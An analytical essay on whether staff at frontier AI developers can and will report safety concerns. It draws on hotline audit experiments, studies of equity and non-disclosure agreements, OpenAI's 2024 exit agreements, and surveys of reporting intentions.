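An earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), gives the details. Soltes drew 250 companies at random from 685 large and medium-sized listed American firms. Each concern ended with a question, so that a working hotline would have to reply:

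- A city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for an event at his child's school, and the company may later need his vote on zoning.
- A supervisor wants to delay paying some invoices until the next quarter.
- A colleague appears in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives a client's account to staff who drink with the client, which shuts out someone who does not drink for religious reasons.

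Soltes found 53 obstacles at 49 companies. Many companies linked to the vendor's general home page, which gave reporters no way to reach the right form. Others had broken websites, disconnected phone lines or email addresses that rejected messages. One "anonymous" address accepted email only from the company's own accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone said Soltes had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call back and offer to take an anonymous report.

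He could not test 19 companies, in some cases because the contact details were behind a staff login. Outsiders would have the same difficulty testing AI developers that do not publish their policies.

He sent the concerns only by web form or email, because phone operators varied widely in how well they wrote down what he told them. This variation matters more for a technical report, because an operator who has never heard of a test for dangerous capabilities could easily lose the detail that makes the complaint serious. An engineer should therefore write her report herself.

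Of the 638 concerns he submitted, 64 received no real answer within two weeks. The average first reply took 4.7 days. Companies answered questions about staff conduct about as reliably as financial ones, which counts against the view that most hotlines exist only for show. Faster-growing companies replied more slowly. The estimates imply that a company whose sales doubled in a year would take about two days longer. Few companies in the sample grew that quickly, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly OpenAI or Anthropic would reply.

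Most companies asked for more information before giving any advice, but 46 answered the parking lot question outright, 52% of them with "yes" and 47% with "no". One company explained at length why a single council member could not decide a zoning case. Another said its bribery and lobbying policies specifically prohibited the favour. Both may have been right under their own policies. Still, companies given identical facts split almost evenly on a fairly ordinary question of judgment. A dispute over test design is much harder to judge.

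Soltes found that a company's characteristics explained little about how it answered, and suggests that the people and procedures behind the hotline may matter more. The chance that a reply to the invoice question described the matter as serious was 18% when a named person signed it and 4% otherwise. Signing may make people more careful, or people may be more likely to sign when they think a matter is serious. Two companies referred the invoice question to human resources, as if it were a disagreement with a supervisor, so reports can go to the wrong department.

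The study covers access to the channel and provides limited evidence of how well recipients understand a report. It cannot show whether they would act on one, because Soltes did not answer their follow-up questions.

### A similar test for an AI developer

An AI developer would have to agree to a full version of this test, since an outsider cannot see what happens to a report after the first reply. The board's safety committee could commission an outside auditor to run it. Soltes's university feared that a company might sue over false statements, and the developer's consent would also remove most of that risk.

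The people who handle reports could know that tests happen, but not when. Engineers should write the test reports and avoid making them too polished, because compliance officers told Soltes that his first drafts were too precise to pass for real reports.

| Test report | Good response |
|---|---|
| A manager knowingly skipped a test that the framework requires | An investigation, and immediate steps to preserve the logs |
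| A team stopped after 40 prompts, and the framework sets no number | Questions about what the test had to detect, and a review by an expert outside the team |
| Someone in another department heard that a test went badly | A check of the test records that does not expose the source |
| The team ran the test properly, but the reporter misread the result | An explanation that a sceptical expert would accept |

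Before sending each report, the auditor would ask independent experts to list the questions they would want answered. He could then measure how long the report took to reach someone who asked those questions, and check whether that person could summarise the concern correctly. He could also give the same report separately to two reviewers to see how much the answer depends on who reads it. The auditor should also check whether the team's manager learned enough to guess at a source.

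Test reports are harder to disguise when real ones are rare. If a developer normally receives one or two technical reports a year, four in a month would look suspicious, so the auditor would have to spread them over a year or two. The company would also need a firm rule that staff treat every report as real until the auditor says otherwise, or someone might dismiss a genuine warning as a drill.

A few tests are better at finding faults than at proving there are none. One rejected email is enough to show that an address does not work. But a channel that mishandled 26% of reports would have about a 5% chance of handling all ten test reports correctly.

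### Ambiguous evidence and other witnesses

None of these experiments shows how an engineer decides whether a doubtful result is worth reporting. In the Hamburg game, the employer either broke the law or did not. The online worker had clearly ignored his instructions. Soltes used some ambiguous cases, but he tested the companies that received the reports, not the people who might make them.

The experiments also provide little evidence about group size. In the Hamburg game, only one employee saw each offence, so he had no reason to wait for someone else to report it. The six people who know about the 40 prompts may take one another's silence as a sign that the test was fine.

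A much older experiment suggests how strong this effect can be. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. When students were alone, 75% reported it. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each student had independently had a 75% chance of reporting it, someone would have done so in 98% of the groups. Of the students who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

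Smoke from a vent is an ambiguous sign, and the students seem to have taken each other's calm as evidence that it was harmless. The experiment had only eight groups of three strangers, who had a few minutes to decide whether to report it. Engineers can talk to one another for weeks, and a colleague who objects openly may have the opposite effect from the actors. The result is still a reason not to assume that a problem is more likely to reach the hotline because more people saw it.

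A developer could test the effects of ambiguity and group size using records of past evaluations whose outcomes experts now agree on. Researchers would show the records to technical staff and ask whether they would report what they saw. They would tell half the staff that nobody else had seen the record and the other half that five colleagues had, and they would vary how clear the evidence was. If 40% of people would report alone and 25% in a group, the researchers would need about 150 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing two levels of clarity would require about 600 people in total, as many as took part in the Hamburg experiment.

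## Equity and confidentiality agreements

The students in the Hamburg game risked a few euros by reporting their employer, while an engineer at an AI developer may risk millions of dollars in shares. The engineer has usually also signed an agreement that limits what she can say about her work.

### Stock options at companies that misreported

An employee stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. It pays only if the share price ends up above that price, so staff who expose inflated accounts could make their own options worthless. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tests whether companies give ordinary staff more options while misreporting.

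One study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits brought against 663 companies in the United States between 1996 and 2011. From the start of the alleged misreporting until its discovery, the companies granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% in a control group. Fortune (2017) reports a smaller increase, 14%, during periods of alleged misreporting, presumably from a different comparison. Among the companies accused of misreporting, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid a whistleblowing allegation.

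The study includes only allegations that became public. It would probably leave out an employee who reported to the hotline and then dropped the matter, so the result may not hold for internal reports. It also leaves out fraud that staff never revealed, so the real effect of stock options could be larger.

Companies could also have had innocent reasons for granting the extra options. A company that inflates its profits appears to be growing quickly, and fast-growing companies tend to hire a lot and pay in options. Call and colleagues compared each company's misreporting years with its other years, but its apparent growth may also have peaked while it was misreporting. Sloan, in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, argues that the evidence is "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

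The amounts also seem too small to keep many people quiet about fraud, unless the company gave most of the options to the few who knew. In a company worth $1 billion with 2,000 staff, the extra 0.87% would cover shares worth about $4,350 per person, and options on those shares would be worth less.

Later work does not settle the question. *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) suggests that monitors pay more attention to the quality of a company's accounts when its ordinary staff receive large equity grants. Equity might therefore attract outside scrutiny even if it makes staff less willing to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* gives arguments in both directions. Equity could encourage whistleblowing because shareholders gain in the long run from stopping fraud early, but the paper also cites research by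 Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock reduced whistleblowing. One possible reason is that people who can sell at any time would rather sell before bad news comes out than release it themselves.

Anthropic's staff hold options that are probably less sensitive to a fall in the share price than those of most employees in the 2016 study. Their exercise price is $2.91, according to 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 상장 '대박'⋯직원 평균 주식 보상 580억원*, and the company listed at $83 a share. A 10% fall from that price would cut their gain from exercising by about 10%. The same fall would eliminate the gain on an option to buy at $75, because the share price would be $74.70. Each dollar of equity therefore gives Anthropic's staff less reason to hide bad news than a dollar of newly granted options would, but they have far more dollars at stake.

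### Who controls the shares

Employees usually earn their equity over several years, and they normally lose any they haven't yet earned, called unvested equity, if they resign or the company fires them. Any employer that pays in equity has this power over a potential reporter.

A private company also has power over shares that have already vested, because staff can't sell them on an open market. They usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy their shares. The company decides when to hold one, who can take part and how much each person can sell. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, notes that staff may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any, so being excluded from a sale could hurt even someone whose shares are worth a lot.

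| Equity | If the employee loses her job | Can the employer stop her from selling? |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested | She normally loses it | Yes |
| Vested, private company | She keeps it, unless the contract lets the company take it back | Largely, because it controls the sales |
| Vested, listed company | She keeps it | Only for limited periods |

OpenAI had held at least eight employee share sales in five years by June 2026, and employees had received more than $9 billion from them. Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender* reports that over 600 current and former staff sold $6.6 billion in shares in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each. OpenAI let each person sell up to $30 million, three times the previous limit, but people who had joined after the launch of ChatGPT first had to hold their shares for two years.

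In August 2026, OpenAI bought about $7 billion more of its employees' shares, using its own money rather than investors' (CTech, *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a public listing that year (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). For now, the main way for employees to sell their shares is to a buyer OpenAI chooses, which can be OpenAI itself.

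Anthropic's staff were in the same position until the company listed in November 2026. At the listing price, their options and restricted stock units (promises of shares once they vest) were worth about $232.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). The average was about $44 million per employee, but early hires had far more than recent ones. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that at least 400 employees had $100 million or more. *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO* (The Jerusalem Post) roughly estimates that people hired in the last two years had $10 million to $35 million.

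Staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes further releases over the following year. These lock-up restrictions follow a published timetable, so a manager could not easily use them to punish one engineer.

A listing creates a different problem, because standard prospectus wording, such as Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, makes sales subject to the company's insider trading policy as well as any lock-up. An employee who knows about a serious undisclosed problem usually may not trade until it becomes public. What the engineer learned about the test could therefore stop her from selling the shares that make her afraid to report it.

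### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. According to her account, as quoted by Futurism, anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

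OpenAI's paperwork made the threat to departing employees' vested equity explicit. One letter gave departing staff 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. Other documents gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' equity or stop them from selling it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned that spring after losing trust in the leadership's ability to handle advanced AI responsibly. He refused to sign the agreement, which he expected to cost him about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Employees who quit usually expect to lose unvested shares, but Kokotajlo stood to lose shares he had already earned. Protection against dismissal would not have helped him, because he had already left.

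Altman apologised within days. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents containing such terms bore the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. Executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely, so the signatures do not prove that he knew about the provision.

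OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested units and never would, whether or not they had signed. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from the clauses they had already signed, except where a clause bound both sides.

OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's equity doesn't show that the clause had no effect. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, a manager whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out. OpenAI would have confiscated no shares whether nobody feared the clause or everyone feared it enough to sign and stay quiet.

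That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's other agreements. They alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such disclosures.

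Several things have changed since, besides the publication of OpenAI's reporting policy. In October 2024, Anthropic promised in its revised safety framework that non-disparagement clauses would not stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or from disclosing that such a clause existed. SB 53 now bars large developers from using contracts to prevent the disclosures it protects. Former employees also took part in OpenAI's share sales in 2025 and 2026, so people who leave no longer seem to be excluded. But OpenAI still controls when it holds sales, and an employee who has heard about what happened in 2024 may not trust it to treat critics fairly.

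### The expected cost of reporting

A simple way to estimate how much equity discourages reporting is to multiply the chance of losing one's job by the unvested equity one would forfeit. The figures below are invented, though $10 million of unvested equity is plausible for a recent hire at Anthropic. The table adds the pay each person would lose while looking for work. In the last column, a rival employer replaces part of the researcher's lost equity.

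| | Corporate employee | AI researcher | AI researcher with a rival's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | $20,000 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Equity from the new employer | None | None | $6 million |
| Lost pay | $40,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total loss if fired | $60,000 | $10.1 million | $4.1 million |
| Chance of being fired | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected cost | $3,000 | $505,000 | $205,000 |

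Without the rival's offer, the researcher's expected cost is nearly 170 times the corporate employee's. Even at a 0.1% chance of dismissal, her expected cost would be $10,100, more than three times his expected cost at a 5% chance. A developer would therefore need to offer its researchers far more convincing protection than an ordinary company offers its staff.

But comparing the losses in dollars exaggerates the difference, because money matters less to people who already have a lot of it. Suppose the corporate employee has $200,000 in savings and the researcher has already cashed out $15 million. If each doubling of wealth is equally valuable to a person, losing the job would hurt the researcher about twice as much as the employee, rather than 170 times as much. By this measure, Kokotajlo's expected loss of $2 million would have hurt him nearly four times as much as the researcher's loss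 of $10.1 million would hurt her, since it would have left him with only 15% of his wealth. A developer can therefore put far more pressure on staff who have not yet been able to sell their shares, even if those shares are worth less.

A successful report could also lower the value of the reporter's own shares. If the report delayed a launch and the share price fell by 1%, a reporter with $20 million in equity would lose $200,000. Protections against retaliation would not cover this loss, because it would result from the fall in share price and not from retaliation.

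### Reasons equity may matter less

Many staff now have enough cash to live on for the rest of their lives. Ten percent of the average holding at Anthropic is about $4.4 million before tax, and some OpenAI staff have sold up to $30 million at once. Someone with that much money can afford to lose a job over a principle, but she can also afford to resign quietly, so secure wealth may produce more departures as well as more reports. A compliance officer learns nothing about the test from a departure unless someone asks the employee why she left.

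Some employees also chose not to sell when they could have. Anthropic's sale in early 2026 was smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had wanted to buy, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Staff may have expected a better price after the listing. People who choose to keep most of their wealth in their employer's shares are probably not very worried about losing it, but they also have more to lose from a scandal.

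Plans to donate equity complicate this further. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, and many OpenAI staff have moved shares into funds that they can use only for charity. A researcher who intends to donate her shares has less to lose personally. But she might still think that a fall in the share price would mean fewer lives saved, if the charities she supports would have spent the money well.

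AI developers compete hard for researchers, so many who lose a job can find another quickly. This helps most when the concern did not become public. A rival may hesitate to hire someone whose dispute with her last employer was in the newspapers, although it may also want her because she is careful.

Finally, shareholders lose money if a model causes a disaster. If rerunning the engineer's test would lower the share price by 1% and a disaster would halve it, shareholders gain from the rerun when it cuts the chance of disaster by more than two percentage points. In the earlier example, one expert's objection meant a 16% chance of a serious flaw, and a rerun always found it. Shareholders would then gain if more than one in eight flawed launches would lead to a disaster.

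This argument applies only to people who expect to still own their shares when the disaster happens, so it is stronger when a lock-up prevents them from selling. It is also easy to overestimate how closely staff watch a possible 1% loss. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed that Friday at $88.30, a fall of 21%.

### When states limited confidentiality agreements

Most private employers in the United States use non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreements, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*. Beginning in 2019, three states stopped companies from using them to hide unlawful conduct. *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026) examines what workers then wrote about their employers on Glassdoor, a website for anonymous reviews.

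In a working-paper version, Sockin and colleagues found that the laws lowered companies' average ratings by about 5%, enough to take an employer from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. In their 2022 draft, they also found more negative content in the reviews and more work-related complaints to federal agencies. The complaints are stronger evidence that people disclosed real problems, since complaining to an agency takes more effort than giving a low rating.

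The laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the limits on agreements. This uncertainty matters to an AI developer because it could remove its non-disparagement clauses without making staff feel any safer from their managers.

Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that companies also received more press coverage after states weakened non-disclosure agreements about misconduct, and that the articles became more negative. Most of the increase concerned legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and it was concentrated among companies with large workforces and a lot of media attention. OpenAI and Anthropic now fit that description well. The articles also moved share prices more, which could make staff with equity more reluctant to talk.

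Changes in how employers act would be better evidence than changes in what workers say. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after such laws, and that companies filled vacancies faster. Employers may have fixed problems once they could no longer hide them from applicants. AI developers might respond to the same pressure, since they compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. But the pressure on them may be weaker, because applicants can understand an injury rate more easily than a dispute over how many prompts a test needs.

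The laws would not clearly protect the engineer's own complaint, because they concern unlawful conduct and her team may have broken no rule. She might still speak more freely if people around her did. A broad agreement can also keep her from discussing things it could not lawfully cover, since few engineers want to challenge a contract in court. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) argues that such agreements do harm even when employers do not enforce them, and that narrowing them would not threaten the most valuable secrets, which other laws protect.

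Sockin and colleagues add that silence hurts good employers, because applicants cannot tell them from bad ones. A careful AI developer therefore has a selfish reason to let its staff talk. Outsiders would learn something if its employees were free to criticise it and mostly did not, but they learn very little from the silence of people who have signed away that right.

These studies measure disclosures outside the company, not reports to an internal hotline. Making outside disclosure easier could draw reports away from the hotline, as Dodd-Frank's rewards may have done with accounting complaints. It could also make managers take the hotline more seriously, because employees they ignore can take their concerns outside the company.

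### Secrecy between teams

Confidentiality can also stop colleagues from talking to one another. In *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements*, Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022) point out that companies use agreements to stop workers from sharing critical information with each other as well as with the public. Some AI developers also divide information by project. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff developing the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

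Secrecy between teams can stop staff from noticing a problem, whereas secrecy towards outsiders does not. Suppose the engineer's team knows that its test stopped after 40 prompts, and a security team knows that attackers usually need about 200 to get past the model's safeguards. Neither fact is alarming alone, but together they suggest that the test stopped too early. If 10% of a developer's 5,000 staff know each fact, independently of whether they know the other, about 50 people know both. If the two teams are not allowed to talk to each other, there may be no such people. Better protection and a generous share policy would not help then, because no one would have anything to report.

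Keeping a test secret within a team also prevents secondhand reports, which were especially useful in the corporate records. Suppose six people know about a test and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, while 30 people on neighbouring teams would each have a 2% chance if they heard about it. The chance of at least one report is about 26% if the test stays secret within the team and 60% if the neighbouring teams hear about it. In the second case, a manager trying to identify an anonymous reporter would also have 36 people to consider instead of six.

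No published study appears to measure how often this happens at AI developers. Developers have good reasons for some secrecy, since a stolen model could be dangerous and a test for biological weapons may contain information that few people should see. But the number of prompts in a test is rarely that sensitive. A developer could keep its training methods and the dangerous content of its tests within small groups, while letting all technical staff see what each test was meant to detect, how long it ran and who decided to stop it.

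Where even that is too risky, the developer could give a few reviewers access to every team's tests. One of them might connect the 40 prompts with the 200. The reviewers would also need written permission to report the details to the hotline, because an engineer who has to guess whether the compliance officer is allowed to know about a project will probably leave out the facts that make a report useful.

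## Surveys and interviews on willingness to report

Most research on whistleblowing asks people what they would do, because people who have reported wrongdoing are hard to find. *Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) notes that one research team took four years to find 127 of them. Surveys of staff at AI developers face the same difficulty, so their value depends on how well respondents predict their own behavior.

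### Intentions and actual reports

*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with intentions to report than with actual reports. This is unsurprising, since people who have just described themselves as principled will probably also say they would report a crime. Actual reporting also depends on things a questionnaire leaves out, such as who else was present.

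The pooled studies used different designs, and for some factors they measured only intentions or only actual reports. Oelrich therefore asked about both in one survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at their company described what they did, and the rest said what they would do.

Of the 233 people who answered about a real case, about 42% had reported it. Those who answered about an imagined case averaged 3.35 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely to report) to 5 (very likely), a little above "undecided". Each extra point of fear of retaliation lowered the reporting score by 0.32 points in real cases but only 0.08 in imagined ones.

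The scoring exaggerates this gap. Oelrich counted a real report as 5 and silence as 1, while answers about imagined situations could fall anywhere from 1 to 5, so the real answers were more spread out. Dividing each figure by the standard deviation of its group's answers cuts the ratio from 4 to about 2.3. In a stricter comparison limited to the "very likely" and "very unlikely" answers, the difference nearly vanished. People probably underestimate how much fear will affect them, but the size of the error is unclear.

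*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) used a much larger survey, answered by 42,020 US federal employees in 2010. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency. Of these, 1,764 reported it to someone with the power to act and 1,312 told nobody. Most of the others told only friends, family or co-workers. The table shows which attitudes were associated with reporting among people who had seen such activity, after controlling for the other factors in the survey.

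| Attitude | Said they would report in future | Had reported |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others and for society | More likely | More likely |
| Worry about seeming disloyal or harming colleagues and the agency | Less likely | Less likely |
| Fear of reprisal | Less likely | No clear link |
| Doubt about whether a problem is serious enough or the proof sufficient | No clear link | Less likely |

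The bottom row matters most for AI developers. Each extra point of doubt on a four-point scale was associated with 17% lower odds of having reported, but doubt had no clear link with what the same people said they would do in future. Some who had kept quiet may have exaggerated their doubts afterwards to excuse themselves. But the engineer's difficulty is that she can't tell whether 40 prompts were enough. Asking her whether she would report "a serious safety problem" removes the doubt that would stop her. A better survey would show her an ambiguous test record, or ask about the last time something worried her and what she did next.

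The row on fear seems to contradict Oelrich, perhaps because the two surveys measured different fears. The federal questions mostly concerned promotions, bonuses and appraisals, while Oelrich also asked whether people expected a thorough investigation and trusted the company to protect their identity. Federal employees who cared more about confidentiality and protection from reprisal were less likely to have reported, so fear may have mattered to them too. A survey at an AI developer should have separate questions about dismissal, exclusion from projects, being identified and being ignored, because each needs a different remedy.

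### Friends, managers and neighbouring teams

The 2005 meta-analysis also found, unexpectedly, that people seemed more willing to report someone close to them. *Psychological and Hierarchical Closeness as Opposing Factors in Whistleblowing* (Batolas, Perkovic and Mitkidis, 2022) explains this by separating personal closeness from closeness in rank. It pooled 22 experiments with 4,316 participants, all measuring intentions to report. Personal closeness to the wrongdoer lowered willingness to report by 0.46 standard deviations, and closeness in rank raised it by 0.34. People are therefore most willing to report a peer they don't know well. If the manager who stopped the engineer's test is also her friend, both effects discourage her from reporting.

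*Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) examines how teamwork affects actual reports. It uses the same federal survey and covers 2,901 people who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee.

| Who did it | Share reporting, least cohesive teams | Share reporting, most cohesive teams |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the witness's own team | 61% | 48% |
| Someone outside it | 42% | 59% |

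These are estimates from a statistical model, and cohesion was measured by one question about whether a spirit of cooperation and teamwork exists. The causation might also run the other way, with reporting a colleague making a team less cohesive. But the pattern held among people whose agencies had not identified them as the source, and among those who suffered no bad reaction from colleagues or managers.

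Bergemann and Aven suggest that a close team protects its own members but also gives them the confidence to report outsiders. An AI developer with close-knit teams should then expect more warnings about a test from neighbouring teams than from the team that ran it. Strict secrecy between projects would therefore do more harm at such a developer than at a company with divided teams.

### Loyalty to an employer

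Researchers disagree about whether committed employees report more. *ホイッスル・ブローイングと情緒的・継続的コミットメント*, a Japanese paper on commitment and whistleblowing, lists three rival views: that commitment encourages reporting, that it discourages it, and that people with moderate commitment report most. Somers and Casal found support for the third view in a national sample of management accountants (*Organizational Commitment and Whistle-Blowing*). A plausible explanation is that people with little commitment don't care enough to act, while the most committed don't want to embarrass the organisation. However, the study measured only the accountants' stated intentions.

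Loyalty may also affect where people report a concern. Dungan and colleagues cite research by Chen and Lai in which people who reported outside their organisation were less committed to it and less worried about damaging it. A loyal employee might therefore be more willing than others to use the hotline and less willing to contact a regulator. The federal survey offers little support for this, because concern about loyalty did not predict which channel people used.

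The agency's behavior did predict whether staff kept their reports internal. Staff who thought their agency treated people fairly, or who had learned from it how to report and what their rights were, did so more often. These effects were small. About 80% of those who reported used only internal channels, and rating the agency two points higher for fairness on a five-point scale would raise that to about 84%.

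Only 87 of the 1,764 (5%) reported externally without also reporting internally. AIWI found that most of the named AI whistleblowers in its case collection had first raised their concerns inside the company. A developer will therefore usually get a chance to respond before a regulator or journalist hears about a concern.

Loyalty should matter more when the wrongdoing helps the employer. The purchasing clerk's manager is costing the company money, so a loyal clerk has reason to report him. A shortened safety test gets a product out sooner, and a loyal engineer may see it as a sacrifice the team made for the company. Researchers call misconduct meant to help the employer unethical pro-organizational behavior. Among service-sector employees, commitment to the employer was associated with more of this behavior in companies whose culture valued stability, but there was no clear association in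 companies that valued flexibility. Fast-growing AI developers may be more like the flexible companies, but that is a guess based on one comparison.

Most of the federal evidence concerns waste, which made up 60% of the wrongdoing that people saw. Only 4% involved tolerating a danger to public health or safety.

### Loyalty to a mission

Oelrich surveyed private companies, and Somers and Casal surveyed accountants, so neither result clearly extends to a charity or a hospital. Federal agencies are a closer match, since many people join them to serve the public. There, each extra point of concern for others (attachment to a public purpose) raised the odds of having reported by 32%, while each extra point of concern about loyalty (attachment to the agency) lowered them by 12%. Someone a point higher on both would have about 17% higher odds.

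This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose most devoted staff may score high on both. But the estimate for loyalty was imprecise, and it weakened when Dungan and colleagues controlled for the cost and frequency of the wrongdoing.

Concern for others is also hard to separate from loyalty to the agency. One item in the measure of concern for others asked whether people would make enormous sacrifices "for the good of the agency", which Dungan and colleagues acknowledge could mean loyalty to the agency or commitment to a greater good. An Anthropic employee who believes that the world is safer if Anthropic leads might see no difference between the two. A charity worker has a similar problem if she thinks a scandal would cut donations to the people she helps. Few civil servants, however, worry that a less careful rival will replace their agency. A useful survey of AI staff would therefore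 ask whether they think a safety scandal at their own company would make the world less safe.

### What AI staff have told interviewers

AIWI's 2025 campaign for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies drew on interviews with current and former staff of frontier developers. Many interviewees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One was uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected subtle, indirect consequences for using an official channel, rather than dismissal.

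The fear of subtle consequences is especially hard for an AI developer to address, because a policy against retaliation is easiest to enforce when someone has been fired. If a manager leaves an engineer off the next project after she reports a concern, she may never be able to prove that the report was the reason.

These interviews show that such fears exist but not how common they are. AIWI did not publish the number of people it interviewed, and staff who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. The interviews also took place before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI expanded its own, and many current employees have joined since. AIWI did say it had a fairly good impression of at least one company's system.

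The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, but many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. This fits the guess that AI developers are better at noticing problems than at the later steps of the reporting chain. However, the research covered several industries rather than frontier developers specifically.

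### The AIWI and Coventry survey

AIWI and Coventry University have since opened an anonymous survey to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them from doing so, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff use. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

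AIWI has to keep impostors out of its anonymous survey without learning who the respondents are. It recruits through channels that give a first indication of whether a respondent works for one of the companies. It then looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. A former employee or a well-informed contractor could probably still pass. Requiring a work email address would be a stronger check, but it would deter the people AIWI most wants to hear from.

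On the website, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The promise may refer only to identifying data such as IP addresses, but a security engineer could easily notice the contradiction and leave without completing the survey.

Self-selection is probably a bigger problem than impostors. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 employees have an unresolved safety concern, and 10% of them take part, compared with 2% of everyone else. The survey would receive 200 responses from people with a concern and 160 from people without one, so 56% of respondents would have a concern, compared with 20% of all employees. The survey could instead underestimate the share if the most frightened staff don't trust any survey. Respondents also don't have to name their employer, so the results may not show whether one developer is doing much better than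 another.

AIWI is also a campaigner, and evidence that staff distrust their channels would help its case. Coventry's ethics board approved the survey, but the university is not entirely detached. Dimitrios Kafteranis, a Coventry academic, supported AIWI's campaign for published policies, and a Coventry University research blog argues for robust financial rewards for AI whistleblowers.

The results may still be accurate. Academics who study whistleblowing often favour protecting whistleblowers, and AIWI says it will not rank companies. Readers will be able to judge the report better if it includes the full questionnaire, the number of responses from each recruitment route and the answers of people who had no concerns. A developer could get a better estimate by letting an outside university invite a random sample of its staff.

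### Open debate instead of a hotline

Some staff think a hotline matters little because they can speak up directly. Before Anthropic published its policy, one of its employees wrote in an online discussion that he would report a breach of the company's safety framework by posting in whichever Slack channel seemed best, usually a public one, or a private one for a restricted project. He said colleagues occasionally did this to check on small worries, and he was very confident that they would welcome more serious ones.

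He also tried the anonymous route. He had forgotten the internal link's name but found it by searching. It led to a two-page policy and an outside platform that he could have used from a personal device. He conceded that when only one person could have written a report, the company could do little beyond promising not to retaliate.

His account is good evidence that open debate works for some people at Anthropic, but someone willing to discuss his employer's reporting system in public is likely to be unusually comfortable speaking up. When others asked about complaints against the chief executive, whose sister was then the other person who could receive reports, he replied that he would happily raise anything he could imagine with either of them. A new hire might be less willing to do so. Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues (2013) argue that employees look to their supervisor and co-workers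 when deciding whether to speak up, so the culture he describes could exist on his team but not on others.

Open debate suits contested technical concerns. If the engineer asks on Slack why her team stopped at 40 prompts, someone who knows the answer can reply within minutes, and people on other teams can add what they know. Open debate suits accusations much less well, because few people would post publicly that their manager had knowingly skipped a test, and fewer still that he had harassed them. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers joined a letter in July 2026 as worry about the technology grew, according to Fortune (2026), but sharing a general worry with 1,300 others is safer than challenging one's own manager alone.

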